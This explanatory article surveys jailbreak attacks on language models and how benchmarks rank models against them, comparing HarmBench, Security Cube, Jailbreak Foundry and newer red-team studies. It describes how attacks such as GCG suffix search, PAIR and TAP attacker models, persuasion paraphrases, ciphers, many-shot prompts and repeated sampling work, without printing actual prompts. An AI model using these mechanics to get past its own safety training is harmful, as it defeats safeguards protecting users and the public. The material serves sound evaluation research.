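# Attack-specific robustness: why no language model ranks as most robust against every jailbreak method

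## Jailbreak attacks and how models are ranked against them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, designed to make a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which includes material on fraud, malware and poisons. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In a common form of safety training, people or other models rate sample answers, and the model is trained to give the kind of answer that rates well, which for a harmful request is a refusal.

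Safety training changes how a model tends to respond to requests, but jailbreaks that draw out working answers show that it does not reliably remove the knowledge behind them. Researchers therefore deliberately attack models, a practice called red teaming, and since 2023 they have also used these attacks to compare models. They collect harmful requests, run an attack on several models, and rank the models by how often each complies. The ranking often changes when they use a different attack, so there may be no single most robust model. These changes also give some evidence of how well safety training works against attacks it didn't cover.

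### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that search or disguise requests in the same way. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of red teaming, treats automated attacks as searches and describes each by the space it searches, the goal used to score candidates, and the operation that produces the next candidate. Families also differ in the access the attacker needs. A white-box attack uses the weights or gradients of the model under attack (the target), while a black-box attack uses only the target's outputs. Giving attackers more access to some models than to others can bias a ranking.

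Suffix optimization needs the most access to the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, chosen to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a reply that begins this way usually continues that way. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token, tries a random batch of these swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish. An attacker can also run the search on open models and use the finished suffix on a closed one, which makes it a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, but only 2.1% on Claude.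 They suspected that the GPT models were easier to attack because one of the open models in their search had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

A second language model can search for jailbreak prompts in place of a gradient. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, sees the target's reply and a score for it, and tries again. PAIR needs only black-box access, produces readable text, and often succeeds within twenty queries. Its usual setting ran 30 conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG in the same study. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, in which the attacker model writes several variants at each step (branching) and an evaluator model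 discards the weak ones before they reach the target (pruning). Against GPT-4 Turbo, removing the branching lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing the pruning changed the success rate much less but nearly doubled the number of queries.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, took 40 persuasion techniques from social science, ranging from logical appeals to false promises, and trained a model to paraphrase a harmful request with any one of them. They called the results persuasive adversarial prompts, or PAP. In its basic version, PAP is a static attack because it doesn't revise the paraphrase in response to the target's reply, whereas PAIR is adaptive. The two methods can still produce rather similar text, because Chao and colleagues also instructed PAIR's attacker model to try logical appeals, appeals to authority and role-play.

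Encodings and other disguises hide the request in a cipher, in deliberate misspellings or in a language with little training text. Most need no search or feedback, only a model that can read the disguise. Lin and colleagues think these attacks succeed because the model learned to read such text during general training, but its safety training included few examples of it. Many of these attacks work only on more capable models.

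The simplest jailbreak method is to repeat the request. Chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, so they may answer a request they previously refused. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, 90 tries give a chance of about 60%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. As scored by a language-model judge, none of the requests succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. A rough check by hand put the 100-try figure at 42%. A variant called Best-of-N makes a small random change to the prompt before each new try.

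Many-shot prompts exploit a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The attack needs a long input but no feedback from the model. With only 20 examples, Nguyen and colleagues got 22 of 50 requests past Vicuna 7B, an open model that had answered 12 of the 50 without any attack. They got one past Qwen3 8B and none past Llama 2.

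Finally, an attacker can spread the request over several turns of a conversation. *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks and defenses (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes how such attacks build up context and gradually steer the target model towards content it would refuse if asked outright. The attacker, human or machine, can read each reply before choosing the next message.

### Attack success rate

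The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, define it for one behavior, one attack and one model:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behavior the attacker wants, g is the attack and f is the target model. The attack generates N test cases, x₁ to x_N. The target answers each in at most T tokens, and a classifier c returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behavior and 0 otherwise. ASR is the share of answers that exhibit it. The benchmark fixes T at 512 because, under some older judges, answer length alone changed ASR by up to 30%.

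Suppose an attack writes four test cases for each of three harmful requests. One works on request A, none on request B and three on request C. The formula gives 25%, 0% and 75%, which average 33%. Many papers instead count a request as broken if any test case succeeds. By that count, the same twelve answers give an ASR of 67%, because two of the three requests were broken.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that published comparisons had given some attacks more tries than others. One earlier study reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper also reports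 a test in which plain harmful requests were sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and 83% got through at least once. That is close to the 88% another study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though the two studies used different judges.

The published success rates for PAP differ even more. Zeng and colleagues report over 92% on Llama 2 7B within ten trials. Mazeika and colleagues report 2.7% on the same model, but they used their own version of the attack with a simpler paraphraser, different requests and a different judge, and they averaged over test cases. Both figures may be correct, but a ranking that took one model's score from the first study and another's from the second would reflect differences between the studies rather than between the models. A usable ranking needs the same requests, counting method and attack budget (the attempts, turns,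 tokens, computing or money an attacker may use) for every model.

### The judge

The c in the formula is the judge, the person, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance. Apart from any mistakes they make, judges differ in their criteria. The crudest search for stock refusal phrases and count every response without one as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the resulting code does not run, because they want to measure refusal rather than skill. Other judges also consider how specific and convincing the answer is. Conversations over several turns are harder to judge, since a target may refuse the final request after supplying useful pieces earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, documents this problem.

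Automated judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on the same 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time, while a small fine-tuned classifier agreed 66% of the time and missed 74% of the jailbreaks. A judge's accuracy also depends on the responses it scores. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's classifier matched human labels for 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Changing the judge can have a very large effect on ASR. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rescored 12 million answers from one small model with a stricter judge, and the success rate per answer dropped from 4.4% to 0.3%.

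Changing the judge can also change the models' ranking, even when the attack stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR on three models and scored the responses in three ways.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with written criteria | 8% | 34% | 20% |

*ASR under PAIR, as the share of 50 requests, from Nguyen and colleagues.*

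Llama 2 is the weakest of the three when the classifier judges and the strongest when the language model does. This evidence is thin because each change in rank depends on at least one gap of eight requests or fewer, and the experiment ran only once. The same language model also guided PAIR's search, so its scores are not fully independent. Averaged over all eight attacks in the study, Vicuna was the weakest whichever judge was used. In *MJ* (2026), a study of conversational attacks, three judges also gave largely the same order of easier and harder targets, though their success rates differed somewhat. Switching judges can change a ranking but does not always, and readers cannot tell whether it has from a table that scores one model with one judge and its rival with another.

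The judge must therefore stay the same for every model in a comparison. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses the same panel of five judge models, each from a different vendor, for every target and confirms a jailbreak only when at least four agree.

Even a fixed judge can favor one model, because it may misread some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

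ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. Suppose that on one model it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. The reported ASR is 46%. On the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, and the reported ASR is 60%. The models are equally safe and the table shows a gap of 14 points. Something like this happened with Claude 2.1: the researchers who tested it noted that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for compliance, an error they rarely saw with other models. The remedy is to check the judge against human labels separately for each model and each attack, which few studies do.

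### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People tend to conclude from a table of models and attacks either that no model resists all attacks or that no model ranks first against all of them. Neither conclusion implies the other. The invented cases below assume that the requests, budget, counting and judging are all in order. In each case, two models face a suffix attack and a multi-turn conversation, and a model "resists" an attack if the ASR stays below 5%.

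| Case | Model A: suffix / conversation | Model B: suffix / conversation | No model resists all attacks | No model is first against all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 30% | 70% / 60% | true | false |
| 2 | 1% / 4% | 3% / 2% | false | true |
| 3 | 10% / 60% | 50% / 20% | true | true |

In case 1, both models are vulnerable, but A is the better choice against every attack. In case 2, both models resist every attack, but each does better than the other against at least one. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that "No model is robust to all attacks" is only about whether models resist attacks, so it would hold even if one model had come first in every column of their results.

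The independence depends on the threshold for resistance. If resisting an attack meant an ASR of exactly zero, a model that resisted every attack would rank first, or tie for first, against all of them, and Case 2 could not arise. Case 2 arises because any practical threshold is above zero, so models that resist the same attack can still have slightly different ASRs.

Dominance means that one model does at least as well as every other model against every attack tested, as A does in case 1. A rank reversal occurs when two models change order because the attack changes, as A and B do in cases 2 and 3. With only two models, a rank reversal rules out dominance. With three or more, one model may lead against every attack while two others change order below it, so a rank reversal somewhere in a table does not refute dominance. Refuting it requires finding, for each model, an attack against which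 another model does better. If no model dominates, at least one pair of models must change order.

Averages hide these differences. In case 3, both models average 35%, even though B fails five times as often as A against a suffix attack. Including another suffix attack with similar results would give A the better average, while including another conversation instead would favor B. The difference between A and B in case 3 is attack-specific robustness, which is resistance that shows only against some attacks. General robustness is the part of a model's resistance that shows against all of them.

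Small gaps between models can also be due to chance. With 50 requests, a model whose true rate is 30% can easily score anywhere from about 17% to 43%. Two models that score 28% and 34% under one attack and swap places under the next may therefore be equally robust.

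## Tables that run many attacks on many models

In practice, a fair ranking requires one research group to run the whole comparison. Three groups have done this with enough attacks and models to check whether the ranking changes from one attack to another. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses, though all of those models are now old. Security Cube (Xu et al., May 2026) covers 13 attacks and 10 models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models.

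| | HarmBench | Security Cube | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and models | 18 on 33 | 13 on 10 | 30 on 10 |
| Requests | 510 behaviors, including 200 standard text requests | 200 requests from HarmBench | AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from 2023 |
| Main judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | GPT-4o, with a second model as a check and people to settle disagreements | GPT-4o |
| Among the newest models | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 235B | GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B |

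*Design of the three comparisons.*

### A reversal in HarmBench

In HarmBench, the models R2D2 and Llama 2 7B reverse rank depending on the attack. Against GCG, which searches for a gibberish suffix, R2D2 had an ASR of 0.0% and Llama 2 7B had 34.5%. Against TAP, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt, R2D2 had 76.5% and Llama 2 7B had 5.5%. These figures cover the 200 standard behaviors, which are self-contained text requests. With that many requests, two equally robust models would rarely differ by more than 10 points, but these gaps are about 35 and 71 points.

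R2D2 is a version of the open model Mistral 7B that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, which explains why its advantage is limited to attacks that resemble GCG. HarmBench has 16 text tests, one of which sends the plain request with no attack. R2D2 did better than Llama 2 7B in five, all of which involve searching for a string of tokens. Llama 2 7B did better in ten, and the two tied in one.

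A model's average ASR over these 16 tests depends on the mix of attacks. In the seven tests that use token searches, the ASR averages 0.1% for R2D2 and 13.0% for Llama 2 7B. In the other nine, it averages 31.9% for R2D2 and 2.3% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B therefore has the lower overall average, 7.0% against 18.0%. The two models would have tied if about 70% of the tests had used token searches, instead of 44%, and R2D2 would have had the lower average with any larger share. R2D2's overall average is still lower than that of every open model outside the Llama 2 family, although TAP succeeds against it about three times in four.

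### How far two attacks agree

A rank correlation measures how closely two attacks agree on the order of the models. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite, and it is close to 0 if they are unrelated. Five of HarmBench's models illustrate the calculation.

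| Model | No attack | GCG | TAP | Rank under GCG | Rank under TAP | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 67.3% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 83.0% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

*ASR on HarmBench's standard behaviors, from Mazeika and colleagues. Rank 1 is the most robust.*

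The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Without R2D2, only Orca and Vicuna swap places, and ρ rises to 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Most of the disagreement in this group therefore comes from R2D2, which its developers had trained against one of the two attacks. Even the swap between Orca and Vicuna could be chance, since only 7 points separate them under TAP.

These five models were picked to make the effect easy to see. In so small a group, a single model can change ρ by 0.5, so neither 0.30 nor 0.80 is a good estimate for models in general. Across the 19 models for which HarmBench has GCG and TAP scores, ρ is 0.44, and leaving out R2D2 raises it only to 0.52. Most of the disagreement in the full table therefore comes from other models.

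Whether Orca 2 13B or Qwen 14B is more robust depends on the attack. GCG succeeded against Orca 58.0% of the time and against Qwen 83.5%, while TAP succeeded against Orca 75.0% of the time and against Qwen 57.0%. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, and both models were ordinary chat models of the time rather than demonstrations of a defense.

Much of the remaining agreement comes from the three Llama 2 models, which do well against both attacks. Without them and R2D2, ρ for the other 15 models is only 0.18.

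Model rankings agree more between attacks that work in similar ways. Over the same 19 models, ρ is 0.89 between GCG and a GCG variant that searches for one suffix that works on many requests. It is 0.78 between PAIR and TAP, which both use an attacker model. It is 0.50 between GCG and PAIR, and about the same between GCG and TAP. These numbers are rough because several models are fine-tuned from the same base model and so aren't independent, but they suggest that part of a model's resistance is specific to a type of attack.

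First place is more stable than the rest of the order. In each of the 16 tests, either R2D2 or a Llama 2 model has the lowest ASR among the open models. Without R2D2, a Llama 2 model would come first in every test, though not always the same size of model, and the differences between sizes are mostly small. Among the closed models, Claude 2 stayed at 2% or below in every test it was given, but it was not given all of them. HarmBench is therefore good evidence that models change order when the attack changes, but weaker evidence that no family of models comes first against every attack, because among the open models that result depends on R2D2.

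### First place in Security Cube

In Security Cube, the most robust model still varies by attack, even though no model in the table was built to resist one of the attacks, as R2D2 was. The ten models tested were released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max share all the first places.

| Attack | How it works | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max |
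|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Search guided by token probabilities | **0.0** | 5.0 | **0.0** | **0.0** |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several turns | 53.0 | 35.5 | **25.0** | 73.0 |
| Best-of-N | Small random changes | **3.5** | 4.5 | 4.0 | 26.5 |
| Flip | Reordered text | **0.0** | 26.5 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| PAIR | Attacker model | 16.5 | **14.0** | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model with a store of strategies | 19.5 | 18.5 | **11.5** | 31.5 |
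| ReNeLLM | Request rewritten inside another task | 68.5 | 79.5 | 27.0 | **0.0** |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | **2.5** | **2.5** | 3.0 | 49.0 |
| Multijail | Other languages | **2.0** | 17.0 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| CipherChat | Ciphers | **0.5** | 42.5 | 15.5 | 13.0 |
| CodeAttacker | Request presented as code | 33.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 69.5 |
| PAP | Persuasion | **10.0** | 15.0 | 33.5 | 61.5 |
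| GPTFuzzer | Altered templates | 9.0 | **1.0** | 64.0 | 15.5 |
| Average | | 16.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 35.1 |

*ASR in percent of 200 requests, from Xu and colleagues. Bold marks the lowest of all ten models; for CodeAttacker that is Gemini's 28.0.*

o1-mini is the sole leader against five attacks, Gemini against three, Claude against two and Qwen2.5-Max against one. Models tie for first against the other two. Some of these wins mean very little. Under Best-of-N, for example, o1-mini and Gemini differ by one request out of 200. The three-way tie at zero under LLM-Adaptive may partly reflect limited access, because the attack relies on token probabilities that a closed model may not reveal.

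Larger gaps show that no model in the table dominates. Only o1-mini could, because a dominant model would have the lowest average ASR. But Gemini has a much lower ASR than o1-mini against ActorBreaker (25.0% versus 53.0%) and ReNeLLM (27.0% versus 68.5%). No model resists every attack either, since each of the ten has an ASR of at least 64% against at least one.

The type of attack doesn't reliably predict which models will be more robust. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo both use an attacker model to write the prompts, yet Gemini is far less robust than o1-mini and Claude against PAIR and slightly more robust than they are against AutoDAN-Turbo. Newer models aren't always more robust either. CipherChat succeeded 42.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 9.5% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been worse at working with ciphers, although CipherChat succeeded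 68.0% of the time against Mistral 7B, another 2023 model.

How the scores are summarized also affects the ranking. An attacker who can choose the method cares about a model's worst result rather than its average. By worst result, Gemini ranks first at 64.0%, followed by o1-mini at 68.5%, Qwen2.5-Max at 73.0% and Claude at 79.5%. Gemini's lead over o1-mini could be due to chance, but Claude drops from second to fourth. Even the worst result understates the risk from an attacker who tries several methods, because different methods may succeed on different requests.

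The individual figures call for some caution because the paper's results for Claude are inconsistent. The text gives an average attack success rate of about 17% for both o1-mini and Claude, but the rates in the main table average 23.2% for Claude. A second table gives different results for Claude on the same requests, including 5.0% instead of 26.5% under Flip and 32.0% instead of 15.0% under PAP. With the second table's figures, Claude would overtake o1-mini in robustness against Best-of-N by one request, but o1-mini's two clear losses to Gemini would not change.

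Xu and colleagues also reran the attacks on nine of the models, leaving out Gemini, to check whether newer models did well only because they had been trained on HarmBench. They used new requests chosen to overlap with that benchmark as little as possible. The newer models still did better as a group, but first place again varied by attack. Claude now came first against five attacks, including ReNeLLM, where its ASR fell from 79.5% to 36.0%. Llama 3 8B, which had never come first on the original requests, had the lowest ASR against both DrAttack and PAP. Claude also overtook o1-mini on average, with an ASR of about 22% against roughly 25%.

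Qwen2.5-Max changed the most. Its ASR rose from 0.0% to 74.0% under LLM-Adaptive and from 0.0% to 66.0% under ReNeLLM, the only attack where it had ranked first outright. Differences that large are hard to explain by harder requests alone. Training on HarmBench, a filter that recognized HarmBench requests, or a fault in one of the runs could have produced the zeros. The rerun supports the general finding that no model ranks first against every attack, but it also shows that a model's first place against a particular attack may not hold when the requests change.

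Training a model on a benchmark's requests can also change how it ranks, but the effect depends on the attack. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on HarmBench, its ASR under GPTFuzzer fell from 87.5% to 6.0%, below the 9.0% of the frontier model o1-mini. But the fine-tuned model remained easy to break with other attacks. Its ASR barely moved under PAIR, from 51.0% to 50.0%, and rose under AutoDAN-Turbo, from 52.0% to 64.0%.

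### Averages and outliers in Jailbreak Foundry

Fang and colleagues tested more attacks than Xu and colleagues did, including many from 2025, on somewhat newer models. They used software agents to turn published papers into working attacks. In the original papers' settings, these versions had success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average and by at most 20. These differences matter less for comparing models under one attack, because every model faced the same version of it.

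GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, had an average ASR of 29.5%, but the ASR for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks, including TAP, never succeeded. Two variants of JailCon, which makes the model handle two tasks at once, reached 94% and 90%, and an attack called AIR reached 78%.

The age of an attack doesn't explain this pattern well. A developer might well have trained a model against older attacks, and TAP dates from 2023. But AIR had been public for about a year when GPT-5.1 came out, while the AIM attack was only a few months old and never succeeded.

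GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.1%. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it, and only five reached 20%. Yet Mousetrap, which hides the request behind several steps of scrambling that the model has to undo, succeeded 82% of the time. An attack that presents the request as part of a crime report reached 51.1%. GPT-OSS-120B's average is a third of GPT-5.1's, but an attacker who knows which method works best on each model would succeed 82% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 94% against GPT-5.1.

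GPT-OSS-120B does not dominate the table either, because Mousetrap succeeds more often against it than against GPT-5.1. This follows from the reported averages. Mousetrap is one of five attacks that generate random variants of a prompt and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the five average 50.9%, so their success rates add up to about 254 percentage points. The two JailCon variants account for 184 of those points, which leaves at most about 70% for Mousetrap, compared with 82% on GPT-OSS-120B. The order reverses under the stronger JailCon variant, which succeeds 0% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 94% on GPT-5.1. A dominant model would have the lowest average, and only GPT-OSS-120B does, so no model in this table dominates.

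At the other extreme, GPT-3.5 Turbo has an average attack success rate of 78.8%, and each of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time. So in the same table, models near the top can switch places by large margins depending on the attack, while a model near the bottom does badly against all of them.

Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks in two ways, by how they search for a prompt and by how they disguise the request. Revising the prompt after reading the target's replies was the best search method on average across all ten models, with a success rate of 60.3%. On GPT-4, revision succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for random variants. On GPT-5.1, random variants did better, at 50.9% compared with 26.8% for revision. The researchers suggest that feedback is more useful when a model's refusals give the attacker more information.

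However, the result for GPT-5.1 depends on very few attacks. Without the two versions of JailCon, the remaining three attacks that use random variants average about 23.5%, slightly below the six that revise their prompts. JailCon's disguise may matter more than its search method. The table can't separate the two effects, because nobody ran the same disguise with each search method.

The pattern is similar for attacks that disguise the request. Presenting the request as code, an equation or another formal structure was the most effective type overall, at 66.0%. It averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Scrambling or encoding the request averaged 26.0% on GPT-5.1. The same two outliers raise that average, and the other nine attacks of this type average about 11%.

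The researchers say this is because commercial assistants have to handle code and structured documents reliably, which gives attackers more opportunities, while a model meant for research can refuse suspicious formats more freely. This is plausible, but only three attacks use formal structures, and the comparison doesn't test the explanation because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Cost, settings and age

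Each of the three tables runs the same attacks on all its models, but some attacks use far more tokens than others. Xu and colleagues found that, against Llama 3 8B, CodeAttacker used about 900 tokens and LLM-Adaptive about 444,000, or about 500 times as many. The two attacks had nearly the same average success rates across the ten models, at 54.6% and 57.7%. They count equally towards a model's average, although CodeAttacker is practical for almost anyone and LLM-Adaptive requires far more computing. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that PAIR used many more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or AIR, which had competitive success rates.

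The two 2026 comparisons mostly run each attack with the settings from its original paper. This keeps the attacks faithful to the papers, but each column then shows results for only one stopping point. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the stopping point can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna 7B, as scored by a language-model judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story. When each attack was limited to five responses per request, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed DeepInception by 50 percentage points.

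This experiment changed the ranking of attacks against one model, so it doesn't show that the ranking of models would also change. But if a model soon stops refusing when an attack is repeated, a table based on only a few tries will overstate its robustness.

The choice of judge can also change how the attacks rank. In the same study, translating requests into languages with little training data was the most successful of eight attacks when the judge searched for refusal phrases (96.0%) and the least successful when a language model scored the answers (2.7%). Of 50 final responses checked from Vicuna, 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

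A high ASR may also have little to do with the attack. Zephyr 7B complied with 83.0% of HarmBench's standard requests when no attack was used, and TAP's success rate on it was the same 83.0%. The score reflects how little safety training the model had. To separate the two effects, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent the same requests to each model with and without an attack. Their resilience gap is

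RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Across eight open-weight models and eleven single-turn attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, averaged about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero.

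Three of those larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may have been refusing prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whatever the prompts asked for. Maple and colleagues also consider three other explanations: real robustness, errors by the judge and the models' failure to understand the disguised requests. The gap between the rates with and without an attack cannot replace ASR for ranking models, because a model that often responds unsafely without an attack will have a small gap. Among the five HarmBench models in the earlier table, Zephyr would rank first against TAP with a gap of zero. A useful comparison reports the rates both with and without an attack.

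For anyone choosing a model today, the most important limit of these tables is that the models in them are old. Even GPT-5.1, among the newest in the three tables, is about a year old, and developers have replaced most of the others. The results show that how models rank can depend on the attack, and that this holds across several generations of models, but they don't establish which current model is strongest against any given attack.

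The evidence on newer models is less detailed. In *proprietary problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed frontier models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. This extends the finding to closed models from 2026, although it compares two broad kinds of attack rather than many specific ones.

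*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Among four leading models in July 2026, the estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. The testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. These prices are easier to interpret than an average over attacks with very different budgets. But each price reflects only the cheapest attack the testers found, so the prices don't show whether the models would rank differently under another attack.

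## Signs that some models are stronger against everything

Model rankings often change with the attack, but a few models have ranked first or close to it against every attack in a comparison. The earliest clear case is in HarmBench, where R2D2 and Llama 2 7B swap places. Mazeika and colleagues ran eight of their 16 text tests on Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023.

| Test | Claude 2 | Lowest ASR of any non-Claude model |
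|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.0% | 0.0% (Llama 2 7B and 70B) |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.0% | 0.0% (Llama 2 70B) |
| Attacker model without feedback | 0.5% | 0.1% (Llama 2 70B) |
| PAP | 0.1% | 0.7% (Llama 2 7B) |
| PAIR | 2.0% | 7.5% (Llama 2 7B and 70B) |
| TAP | 2.0% | 5.5% (Llama 2 7B) |
| TAP, transferred from GPT-4 | 0.0% | 4.0% (Llama 2 7B) |
| GCG, transferred from open models | 1.2% | 0.0% (R2D2) |

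*ASR on the 200 standard behaviors, from Mazeika and colleagues.*

Claude 2 had the lowest ASR of all 29 text models, or tied for it, in six of the eight tests. In the other two it was 0.4 and 1.2 points behind. The larger gap is equivalent to two or three requests out of 200, which would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. Only R2D2, Claude 2.1 and the three sizes of Llama 2 beat it in any test. Claude 2 also had a lower ASR than every OpenAI and Google model in all eight tests, by more than 30 points under PAIR and both versions of TAP.

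Mazeika and colleagues' results for Claude 2 don't support their statement that all the language models have poor robustness against at least one attack. Claude 2's highest ASR over all the text requests in the benchmark's test set was 4.1%, under PAIR. Its highest on any type of request was 10.6%, when an attacker model wrote prompts without feedback for requests that refer to a supplied passage of text. Llama 2 7B did better there, at 7.4%. The chart accompanying the statement shows only open models.

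The statement could still be true of Claude 2, because the eight missing tests include running GCG directly on the model. GCG succeeded 28% to 36% of the time when the researchers ran it directly on each of the Llama 2 models, which look nearly as strong as Claude 2 in several rows of the table. Running it this way requires the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic's interface also applied filters that the researchers couldn't switch off, so some of Claude 2's robustness may come from the filters rather than the model.

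### Fable 5 and two other Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence mentioned earlier, found a similar lead among newer models. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under both TAP and PAP, and counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

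| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: ASR | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP: share of attempts that got a reply | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| TAP: harmful share of replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP: ASR | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP: share of attempts that got a reply | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| PAP: harmful share of replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

*Calculated from the tables in Franco's study. The share that got a reply is the ASR divided by the harmful share of replies.*

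Fable 5 has the lowest ASR under both attacks. Its combined rate is also the lowest, however many of the five judges must agree. The order of the other two models is less certain. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are practically tied under TAP, and Opus 4.8 has the higher combined rate if one or two judges are enough but the lower rate if three or more must agree.

The table separates two ways a model can avoid giving a harmful answer. It can return nothing, or it can return text that the judges find harmless, such as a written refusal. The ASR is the share of attempts that get a reply multiplied by the share of those replies that are harmful. Under TAP, the ASR for Opus 4.8 is 1.7 times that for Fable 5, mostly because Opus 4.8 replied 1.6 times as often. Its replies were about as likely to be harmful as Fable 5's. Under PAP, the ASR for Opus 4.8 is about seven times that for Fable 5, because it replied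 1.6 times as often and its replies were more than four times as likely to be harmful.

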